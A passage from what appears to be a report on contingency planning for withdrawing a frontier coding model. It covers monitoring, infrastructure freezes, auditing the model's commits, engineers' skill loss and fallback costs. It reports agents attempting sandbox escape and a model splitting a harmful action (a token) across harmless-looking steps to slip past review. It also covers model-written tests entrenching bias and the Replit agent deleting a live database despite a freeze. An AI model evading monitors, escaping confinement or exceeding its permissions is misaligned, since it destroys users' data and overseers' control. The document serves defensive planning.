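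OpenAI also found that its monitoring process had misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, the process sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services. A runbook for reviewers should therefore specify that an unsuccessful attempt is not a false alarm.

The rule's main strength is that the activity stops unless someone can show it is safe, so staff don't need proof of harm before they act. Its weakness is that the two 30-minute periods can add up to an hour, during which an agent may take thousands of actions. The monitor on OpenAI's long-running model avoids this delay by pausing a session before anyone reviews it.

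Neither arrangement works if the monitor is down, because it sends no alert to start the countdown. A company can detect this failure by running a harmless test event every few minutes that should trigger an alert. A fixed script can page staff if the alert doesn't arrive. If they can't restore monitoring within 30 minutes, they should pause the agents it covered.

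## When should infrastructure be frozen or made read-only?

A developer that can't check what its agents are doing can freeze some of its systems until people catch up on the checking. It should freeze as little as possible, and for days rather than weeks, because a frozen system still becomes outdated and keeps its existing faults.

### Four ways to hold a system still

| Measure | What it protects against | What continues | How to enforce it |
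|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents limited to reading** | Agents changing or deleting anything | People's own changes; agents explaining code and logs | Remove write permission from the agents' accounts in every repository, database and cluster |
| **Ban on code and configuration changes** | New faults, whether from people or agents | Services as they stand; training runs under way | The repository refuses merges, and the deployment and configuration systems refuse releases |
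| **Halt to new training jobs** | Runs that start on suspect code or with nobody to watch them | Existing runs, including their restarts | The scheduler, which assigns jobs to processors, rejects new jobs |
| **Full stop with state saved** | Harm from anything now running; loss of evidence and training progress | Logins, storage, monitoring, and customer service on separate machines | The scheduler tells each job to save, ends it and blocks restarts |

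An instruction alone is not enough to enforce a freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a "code and action freeze". The agent had been told to do nothing without human approval, but evidently it still had permission to delete data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Most of the details come from the user's posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

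Agents with read-only access still pose two risks. First, an agent that can read secrets and reach the internet can send them out, so the company should also cut the agent's outside connections. Second, staff may follow an agent's bad advice. Amazon says that one of several incidents on its retail site in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for how far the error spread.

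A change ban has to cover configuration as well as code. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages at the company, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare released new software gradually, with checks at each stage, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds, and one such change preceded each outage. The first change was an automatic update to a bot-detection system, so a ban only on changes made by people would not have stopped it.

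Blocking new training jobs can accidentally stop existing runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta recovers when a processor fails during a run. In the simplest method, the system releases all the processors and resubmits the whole job. A scheduler that rejects all new jobs would also reject this restart, and large runs fail several times a day. The scheduler should therefore accept a restart if the job's identity, code and settings match those of the failed run.

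A full stop loses the least work if each job saves its progress first. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that early training jobs restarted from their last checkpoint, or saved copy, after every interruption and lost the work done since. The developers then saved more often and added a way to end a job while keeping its current results. If the model in training is itself suspect, staff should cut off its access to tools and the network before saving.

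Staff should also stop large jobs one at a time. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training those models, starting or stopping an entire run can instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts.

### Two reasons to freeze

The company may have too few competent people to review new changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI developer. It describes how reviewers with a fixed amount of attention can give less to each change as agents write more of them. Monitoring only partly makes up for this, because it may flag a change only after it has merged. The paper is based on public documents, so these are plausible mechanisms, not observed failures.

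If the withdrawn model also reviewed code, its loss worsens the shortage of reviewers. A daily limit on changes suits this shortage better than a ban, and the company can set it at the number its reviewers can read properly. A complete ban makes sense for the first day or two, while managers work out who can review what.

The other reason to freeze infrastructure is doubt about changes the withdrawn model has already made. A freeze preserves evidence and stops new work from building on suspect code, but the suspect code keeps running. If that code controls logins or deployment, staff have to examine it at once or shut the system down.

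A legal order usually creates only the shortage of reviewers, while suspected misbehaviour creates both problems. After a technical failure, there may be no reason to freeze infrastructure, and doing so could delay the repair.

### Auditing the withdrawn model's changes

The proposed procedure is based on how companies respond to a stolen account. Staff first set the period to examine, starting from the first day anyone in the company ran the model with write access, which may be months before its public release. They then copy the logs for that period to storage that no agent can alter.

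They then make four lists. The first covers the code changes the model saved to the repository (commits) and the changes it approved as a reviewer. Many commits will carry an engineer's name, so staff need the harness's records to find them all. The second covers every password, key or token the model created, used or could have read. The third covers scheduled jobs, including anything a later event would trigger. The fourth covers running processes, including other agents' sessions that the model opened.

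Some changes never pass through the repository. To find them, staff can rebuild the software on their most important servers from source and compare the result with what is running.

Staff should work through the lists starting with the most privileged items, which could do the most damage if they were hostile. Credentials come first, and replacing them all is quicker than investigating each one. Staff then save the logs of any process that no employee will vouch for, end the process, and disable scheduled jobs until somebody claims them. These steps take hours and stop anything active from interfering with the rest of the audit.

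Commits take much longer. Code that controls logins and permissions should come first, then monitoring and logging, then the systems that build and deploy everything else. Network boundaries and the storage of model weights come next, followed by training and evaluation code. Customer features and internal tools can wait.

Two people who understand the system should agree on what a commit does before clearing it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's explanation usually arrives with its code, so even a careful reviewer tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code itself. Auditors should therefore read the code before the explanation. They should also review all the changes from one session together, since a model can spread a harmful action over several harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split up a token.

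Passing existing tests is weak evidence if the model wrote them. Carlucci and colleagues call this problem codebase saturation: over months, the agent's tests and documentation, along with any bias it has, become the standard for judging new work. For the most privileged systems, people should write a few new tests.

If reviewers can't clear a commit, they should revert to the earlier version. This is easy when nothing depends on the change. Otherwise, reverting may break later work or reopen a security hole that the model had closed, so staff may have to rewrite the code or isolate the system.

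If a company's model writes most of its code, a complete audit will probably take longer than the company can tolerate a freeze. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model merged a million lines over the period, a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour, and 20 reviewers can each spend five hours a day on the audit. Reading every line twice would take 67 working days, while reading the most privileged 5% twice would take between three and four. The company should end the freeze after clearing the privileged systems and check the rest by sampling.

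An auditor might mistake a hardware fault for tampering by the model. Salpekar and colleagues describe a training run in which 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The cause was silent data corruption, in which a faulty machine computes wrong values without reporting an error. Meta built a tool that repeats identical training steps on a server and compares the results. An auditor could use a similar test to rule out bad hardware.

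### Why a freeze cannot last

Certificates, which let services prove their identity to one another, expire on fixed dates even during a freeze, and services that rely on an expired certificate stop connecting. Attackers also keep working during a freeze, so each newly published vulnerability becomes more dangerous while its patch is on hold. Training hardware needs particular care because its designs are recent. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches, bug fixes, and firmware and driver updates among the hardware's frequent maintenance needs. At Meta, a fatal firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to fail, and a strict ban on changes would have left the bug in place.

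Hardware also fails often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI), Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades.

Newer data show fewer interruptions per server, but in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was nearly four. But the newer job is twice the size, so it is still interrupted about nine times a day.

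Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up the rate from their own smaller job gives only one about every 50 minutes. People could not handle the failures one by one at either rate.

Most of this work doesn't need a language model. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest. The newer job uses a diagnostic program that traces which processors are waiting for which others. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test it, the program identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. A developer that withdraws its language model can leave conventional automation like this running.

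The freeze must not block automated recovery, though. At 100,000 GPUs, failures are estimated to come every 18 minutes, and Meta's older recovery method takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes of training between failures. If a person took eight minutes to approve each restart, the run would make almost no progress. The exception is automation that the withdrawn model wrote or changed. If that model is under suspicion, staff should audit the automation early or go back to a version from before the model had access.

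The faults that automation can't handle are slow to solve. On the 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which staff traced to seven servers. Finding the causes took from several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. A company that has used agents to investigate such faults will miss them most for this work, and it may do better to save and stop a run than to let it continue when nobody can diagnose the problem.

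Unmerged work accumulates during a ban on merging. Suppose staff and fallback agents propose 1,000 changes a day and reviewers can handle 1,200. A five-day ban leaves 5,000 changes waiting. Once it ends, reviewers can clear only 200 of them a day while keeping up with new changes, so the backlog takes five weeks to clear. Queued changes also start to conflict with one another. If the company bans merging, it should also slow down the agents that write the code.

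### Rules for exceptions

During a freeze, operators should be able to replace failed hardware, restart unchanged jobs, renew certificates, revoke credentials and return to a known good release without special permission. Security patches and the audit's own reverts need an exception each time because they introduce something new.

An exception to a freeze can cause the outage the freeze is meant to prevent. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) was responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used web framework. Its staff released the protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool didn't support it, so they switched the tool off. This second change looked harmless, but it went through a system that updates every server within seconds. It triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, causing failures in about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served for 25 minutes.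 The staff had followed an established procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before.

That incident argues for a few strict rules:

- One person requests the exception and another approves it. No agent can do either.
- The request states what harm waiting would cause and how to undo the change.
- The change does only what the emergency requires. Any further change it makes necessary is a new exception.
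- It goes to a small share of machines first, even if it is urgent. Only an attack in progress justifies skipping this.
- The permission expires after a few hours, and someone reviews the change the next working day.

The company must also decide who can start and end a freeze. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public safety frameworks give someone the power to widen a model's deployment but don't name anyone with the power to narrow it. The company may have given someone that power internally. If it hasn't, staff will spend the first hours of an incident arguing over who can order a freeze.

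### Leaving the freeze in stages

After the December outage, Cloudflare banned all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. The wider repair programme continued into spring 2026. The ban almost certainly ended sooner, because Cloudflare normally releases software several times a day, but its closing report gives no end date. A developer should likewise end a freeze when a short list of conditions is met and leave longer repairs for afterwards. The freeze should also expire every two or three days unless the person in charge renews it, so that it doesn't continue just because nobody wants to end it.

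People can resume changing low-privilege systems first, once staff have revoked the withdrawn model's credentials and confirmed that rollback works. The fallback model can follow when reviewers are keeping up. Privileged systems should reopen one at a time as the audit clears them, much as OpenAI restored its workloads. New training jobs can start when their code has passed the audit and someone is available to watch them. At every stage, the company should merge no more changes per day than reviewers can read, and it should go back a stage if the backlog or the error rate rises.

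Each release should also roll out gradually. Cloudflare sends new software first to its employees' traffic and then to increasing shares of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If a check fails, the system automatically restores the previous version. Cloudflare now handles most of its internal configuration changes the same way.

Extra checks on the most critical systems can stay after the freeze ends. Amazon appears to have used such checks to slow changes after its retail outages. Relying on internal documents that several outlets had reported, The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the executive in charge calling the measures "controlled friction".

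It is less clear whether Amazon singled out AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon denies this and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It does confirm that it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems at its cloud division after a misconfigured role caused a brief interruption in December. Such a rule applies to both people and agents, so a developer can keep it in force without establishing which of them wrote each change.

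## Can staff take back work they have delegated to agents?

Staff can take back a small part of their agents' work, provided the company has chosen that part in advance. Engineers' skills may have faded, nobody may have studied the code the agents wrote, and there may be too few people for the volume. Each of these limits needs its own remedy. Practice can help with faded skills, for example, but the company would still need enough reviewers who know the code. The evidence that experienced engineers lose skill is thin, while the shortage of people to read code is much better documented.

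### Skills that fade without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner after taking over. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Takeovers also tend to come when the process is behaving strangely, so they demand more skill than usual from operators whose skills have declined.

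Operators also need to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information or spend time gathering it. An engineer who takes over an agent's half-finished repair is in the same position, even if their skills haven't declined.

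Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies of operators and did not measure skill loss herself. Some of her examples concern the fine timing of manual control, which matters little in software. Her points about memory and diagnosis apply more directly to engineers. So does her warning that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. At Anthropic, junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of the technical workforce, according to the iXBT article on its hiring. Most of its engineers probably learned to code before agents existed, but the company is training fewer successors.

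The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

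Other changes might explain the decline in the detection rate. The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and they attribute it to over-reliance on the software. But even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the rate before its introduction. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the rate both with and without the software.

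*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the software had not improved their detection, so they may never have come to rely on it.

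The Polish result suggests that long experience may not protect a person's skills, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much skill engineers would lose. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, whereas an engineer may hand an agent the whole task and get even less practice. But engineers can usually stop to look something up, while a doctor has to notice a polyp while it is in view.

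Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 software developers who knew Python but not its Trio library into two groups. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, which helps programs do several things at once. One group also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap in scores was largest on debugging questions.

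Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. The developers chose their own approach, so some of this difference may reflect differences between the people who chose each pattern.

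More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study applies to experienced engineers. But it measured how well they learned something new in a single session, not whether they lost skills they already had. It is better evidence that engineers learn little about a system when AI writes its code. Today's agents work with much less human involvement than that chat assistant, so engineers who use them probably learn even less.

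Two other studies provide weaker evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to elite contests, so strong programmers may be less affected. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked an AI for help later solved about 11% fewer puzzles per minute on their own than those who had not, though this may be because weaker solvers asked for more help. Participants also did worse without AI than their earlier results with it suggested, which is a reason not to judge engineers' unaided ability from their current output.

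According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), datasets on real AI use can contain millions of observations but usually don't measure learning, while experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants. None of the studies above followed experienced engineers through months of work with agents and then tested them without agents. Such engineers could probably still do the work, but more slowly and with more mistakes at first.

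### Code that nobody has studied

Engineers who have kept their skills can still struggle with code that no colleague has read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks that suggest such code is becoming common at frontier developers. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they have no idea why.

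These are individual remarks, not a survey. Roon added that people were still reading the code one to one and a half model generations earlier. If that is typical, most of the unread code is recent, and a company could return to code its staff know by reverting several months of changes. It would lose everything useful the agents had built since, so this makes sense only for a few critical systems.

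Code review used to spread knowledge as well as catch faults, because a reviewer has to understand a colleague's change to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues measured review in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024 on changes with detectable AI use, and 54% fewer on other changes. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, and public projects differ from a developer's private code. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, also suggests that review now spreads less knowledge. It reports that 67.5% of the changes people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and that most of these changes closed without an explicit review.

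Staff may need weeks to learn an unfamiliar system. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving a team two months to re-establish its understanding of an important system after the expert on it leaves. That is a proposed deadline, not a measurement, but every 2026 suspension with public dates was shorter. Staff who began studying a system when they lost the model might therefore still be learning it when the model returned.

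### Too few people to read the changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with enough data, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the data don't show exactly how much of the rise it caused, but the paper's main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

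Code review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that careful reading does not increase with the amount of code.

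He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed, so the unreviewed code was not obviously worse. But if the model is withdrawn, people may have to repair code that only a model and perhaps one engineer have read.

From these figures, we can roughly estimate how much work reviewers will have when agents stop. Suppose the company started with 100 pull requests a month. The number of active developers has grown about 1.5-fold, so if they all return to their old pace, they will produce about 148 a month by hand.

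| Pull requests per month | Before heavy AI use | With agents | After agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New** | 100 | 310 | 148 |
| **Reviewed by another person** | 89 | 211 | 132 |
| **Not reviewed by another person** | 11 | 99 | 16 |

*The first two columns apply the company's measured rates. The third assumes that it reviews 89% of new work again.*

If agents had worked at the April 2026 rate for six months, they would leave about 595 unreviewed pull requests when they stopped. Reviewers who can handle 211 a month would have time for 79 of these after reviewing new work, so they would need seven and a half months to clear the backlog. In a three-week withdrawal, they would clear about 9% of it. Even if the company wrote no new code, clearing the backlog would take almost three months.

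Even that is optimistic, because most of the 211 reviews were approvals without a comment, and engineers who write code by hand have less time to review. With agents running, reviewers commented on only about 65 pull requests a month. If they commented on the new work at the old rate of 39%, it would take up about 58 of those 65, leaving almost no careful review for the backlog.

A company that still trusts the withdrawn model can leave the backlog alone. Otherwise it can start with the riskiest tenth of it, which would take about three weeks by the same calculation.

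The people who review code are often the ones a company would need for repairs. After the coding assistant GitHub Copilot arrived, experienced developers gave up some of their own programming to check other people's code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) reports that they reviewed 6.5% more code and their original code output fell by 19%.

A high volume of code changes can overload machines too. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reports that OpenAI employees were making so many changes that they caused outages in the systems that manage the company's codebase. Many engineers had gone from two or three changes a day to more than ten, and each change triggered thousands of hours of tests spread across many computers. The load would fall if agents stopped, but reversing thousands of suspect changes at once could raise it again,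 so a company should reverse them in batches.

### If a weaker model can still help

A company that loses its best model rarely has to work entirely by hand, because it usually still has others. A weaker model can explain unfamiliar code, draft a repair and do a first round of review, so it matters less if employees' skills have faded or they haven't read the code. This is a good reason not to prepare the whole workforce for manual work. A weaker model helps less with the shortage of reviewers, because its agents keep producing changes and more of those changes fail.

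A withdrawal that covers every model with tools is harder to handle. A company might need to make one if it found that its training had taught all its recent models to break out of their sandboxes. A government could also force one by banning agents above a low threshold of capability. OpenAI's September pause came closest to such a withdrawal, but it applied only to the most capable models.

If the company withdrew every tool-using model, staff could still paste code into a chat and ask about it. The assistant in the Trio experiment worked roughly this way. It could see a participant's code and write more but could not run anything, and it did not make people significantly faster. Current models explain code much better than GPT-4o did, so they would probably help more. But people would have to search the codebase, run the tests and watch the cluster themselves. If the company also distrusted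 the models' advice, staff would lose the chat as well.

There would then be far more work than staff could do. Reversing the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic engineer would cut the amount of merged code by almost 90%, though the loss of useful work would be smaller. The company would have to postpone most of its work and assign staff to its most urgent functions.

### Keeping people able to take over

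Regular work without agents is the most direct way to maintain skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. An AI developer could have one engineer from each critical team handle real tasks without agents for a week each quarter. Debugging should take priority, because people need it most in an emergency and the Trio participants who used AI did worst at it. The tasks should include unfamiliar faults, since Bainbridge warns that nobody can rehearse every failure and that operators need general strategies for finding causes.

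Nobody has established how often engineers need such practice, so the weekly rotation is a guess. It may also be unpopular, judging by METR's difficulty in recruiting developers to work without AI. In a milder version, engineers write down their own diagnosis before they read the agent's. This takes only a few minutes and keeps them thinking about the problem, as the higher-scoring Trio participants did.

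Each critical component should also have a human owner and a deputy who can explain how it works without asking a model. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) who knew their code deeply felt that they could fix problems in live systems faster, which is plausible but was not measured. If an owner leaves, the deputy can take over while someone else spends two months learning the component.

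An owner who only approves what agents propose may know no more about the work than anyone else. Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking this with comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the responsible team at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. If the team fails, the company pauses releases that depend on the work until the team understands it.

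If a quarter of all work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal is aimed at the wider risks of automated AI research and has not yet been tested in the real world. A company preparing for a withdrawal could start with only its critical components and audit every one.

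The company can also limit how much unread code accumulates. He and colleagues advise setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. For a critical component, the limit could be the number of changes that its owner and deputy can read properly in a week. Once that many changes are unread, the repository blocks new ones until a person catches up.

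Applying this limit to the whole codebase would lose much of the speed that agents provide. The limit is easier to justify for login systems, deployment and monitoring, which people may have to repair within an hour. The company can let unread changes accumulate in experimental code and internal tools, and accept that work on these may stop during a withdrawal.

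## What does it cost to keep a fallback ready?

For a company with 1,000 engineers, a full set of fallbacks might cost about $15 million a year, and a basic set less than $6 million. Whether either is worth the money depends mostly on how often the company loses a model and how quickly it could switch to another without preparing. These estimates are illustrative, based on list prices, assumed salaries and what large technology companies have spent preparing for other kinds of failure. At an assumed $1,500 per engineer per working day, the company's payroll is $375 million over 250 working days.

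### Standing costs and withdrawal costs

The company pays standing costs every year, even if it never withdraws a model. Other costs arise only during a withdrawal.

| Fallback mode | Standing costs | Costs only during a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | Serving capacity, repeated evaluation, harness upkeep | More failed tasks and more review |
| **Manual runbooks** | Writing, updating and practising them | Staff leave other work to follow them |
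| **Freeze or read-only mode** | Little beyond setting up and testing the controls | Delayed releases and a backlog of changes |
| **Human-operable path** | On-call staff, emergency access, people who know the systems | Overtime and slower operations |

A freeze costs little to prepare but a lot to use, so it suits systems the company expects to stop only rarely. A human-operable path costs money all year, which is a reason to keep one only for functions that cannot wait.

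Moving agents to a weaker model costs little in itself. A conversation loses its cache when it moves, and on Opus 5.5, new text costs 20 times as much as cached text. But at list prices, processing a 500,000-token conversation from the beginning costs only about $2, or about $60,000 for the 30,000 agents Anthropic runs at once.

### Serving capacity

Serving capacity could easily be the largest cost. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the example assumes the same for each engineer. A weaker model is cheaper. In June, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. In November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and again half as much for Opus 5.5.

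At half price, the same volume of text would cost $300 per engineer per day. Keeping that much capacity idle all year would cost about $110 million. List prices probably overstate what a developer pays to run its own models, but a quarter of those prices would still come to about $27 million.

A company can keep a smaller reserve. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, calls a reserve that runs at full capacity a hot standby. A warm standby also works, but it can't handle normal traffic until someone expands it. A warm standby with a tenth of the full capacity would cost the example company about $11 million at list prices.

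The reserve can also do other work until it is needed. Uber used to give each service enough capacity to handle all its traffic from either of two regions, which left half the machines idle. It now runs less important services on the reserve and stops them when a critical service needs the space. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) reports that this cut capacity from 2 times what normal traffic needs to 1.3 times, and that Uber has removed over a million of its roughly four million processor cores. To make this possible, Uber had to fix more than 4,000 cases in which a service depended unsafely on another.

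An AI developer could use its idle reserve for evaluations, small experiments or customers' batch jobs, which don't need immediate answers. Anthropic sells batch processing at half price. If the example company recovered half the value of its reserve this way, a warm standby would cost about $5.5 million a year.

The company may need even less spare capacity, because withdrawing the frontier model frees the processors it was using. If prices roughly reflect the processing each model requires, those processors could handle about twice as much text on the weaker model. The company would need a small running deployment of the fallback model for urgent work and a tested way to load that model onto the freed processors. This doesn't work if the processors have failed, or if the withdrawal is partial and the frontier model still needs them. Customers may also need the freed capacity, since a public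 withdrawal moves them to the weaker model too.

Anthropic already pays part of this cost because it keeps older models in service as automatic fallbacks for customers. For Fable 5.2, these are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Processors reserved for an old model aren't available to new ones, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Storing the weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic calls its commitment to do so "low-cost", but a stored model can't take over within hours.

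No company can afford a reserve for every possible loss. Meta bought enough extra capacity to survive the loss of one data centre region. For the loss of two or more at once, it decided that adding capacity would not scale and would take too long. Instead, according to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), it turns off non-critical features, delays less urgent jobs and, as a last resort, drops some requests. An AI developer could reserve capacity in case it loses its best model, and plan to postpone work if it loses the whole model family.

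### Staff time

Dropbox provides the clearest published example of the staff a standby needs. In May 2020, a script failed halfway through moving the company's service from one site to another, causing 47 minutes of downtime. Dropbox then set up a team of seven with no other duties. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) describes the team's work over more than a year, which ended with Dropbox disconnecting its main data centre from the network. The company cut its estimated recovery time by more than 90%.

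Seven engineers would cost the example company about $2.6 million a year. Dropbox made each exercise cheaper by automating steps, which cut the number of people needed from 30 to fewer than five. In late 2021, each exercise still caused four to five minutes of downtime. Monthly exercises would therefore cause about as much downtime in a year as the 2020 accident did, although a company can schedule them for quiet hours.

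Larger exercises cost more. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of Google's annual disaster drill, says that the drill occupies hundreds of staff for several days, disrupts other work and has sometimes caused accidental outages and lost revenue. At the example company's rates, 300 people for four days would cost $1.8 million before any lost revenue. *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (Data Center Knowledge, 2014) reports that Facebook once shut down a data centre, which used tens of megawatts of power, for a whole day. A drill for a model withdrawal should be cheaper than shutting down a data centre, because the company can block requests to the model and leave its machines running.

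The fallback model also needs regular evaluation, because its results can change whenever engineers update the harness, the tools or the code it works on, even if the model stays the same. The example includes $1.5 million a year for four engineers to run evaluations and maintain the harness.

Keeping one person on call at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Keeping both a person in charge and a deputy on call therefore takes ten. If on-call duty takes up a quarter of their time, it costs about $0.9 million. A developer that already has engineers on call for its services may need few or no extra people.

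Runbooks and practice are cheap by comparison. If two people spend a day on each of 30 runbooks every quarter, and ten engineers work without agents for a week each quarter at half their normal output, the total cost is about $0.5 million.

### Speed given up every day

Some fallbacks slow down normal work. To make models easy to switch, engineers may have to avoid features that only the frontier model supports, or write software to translate between formats. Limits on unread changes to critical code also slow them down. This cost is easy to overlook because it never appears on an invoice. A design that made engineers 1% slower would cost the example company $3.75 million a year.

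| Standing cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Serving capacity** | A tenth of normal agent use, with half its value recovered | $5.5 million |
| **Evaluation and harness upkeep** | Four engineers | $1.5 million |
| **Drills and switching tools** | Seven engineers, as at Dropbox | $2.6 million |
| **On-call cover** | A quarter of ten engineers' time | $0.9 million |
| **Runbooks and practice** | 30 runbooks; ten engineers a week each quarter | $0.5 million |
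| **Design that works with several models** | Engineers work 1% slower | $3.8 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.8 million** |

*Author's illustration. These are assumptions, not any developer's budget.*

Capacity and lost speed make up more than 60% of the total cost. Without them, the basic set costs less than $6 million, but switching would take longer because the company would run the fallback on the withdrawn model's processors and adapt parts of the harness during the withdrawal.

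Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how the company limited this kind of spending when it prepared for sudden power loss. Meta first decided which effects it had to prevent, such as lost data or permanent damage to a data centre, and which it could tolerate, such as brief errors. It also warned that too much protection can disrupt normal operations through false alarms. A developer that made its switch to the fallback model too sensitive would have the same problem, because agents would keep changing models in the middle of their work.

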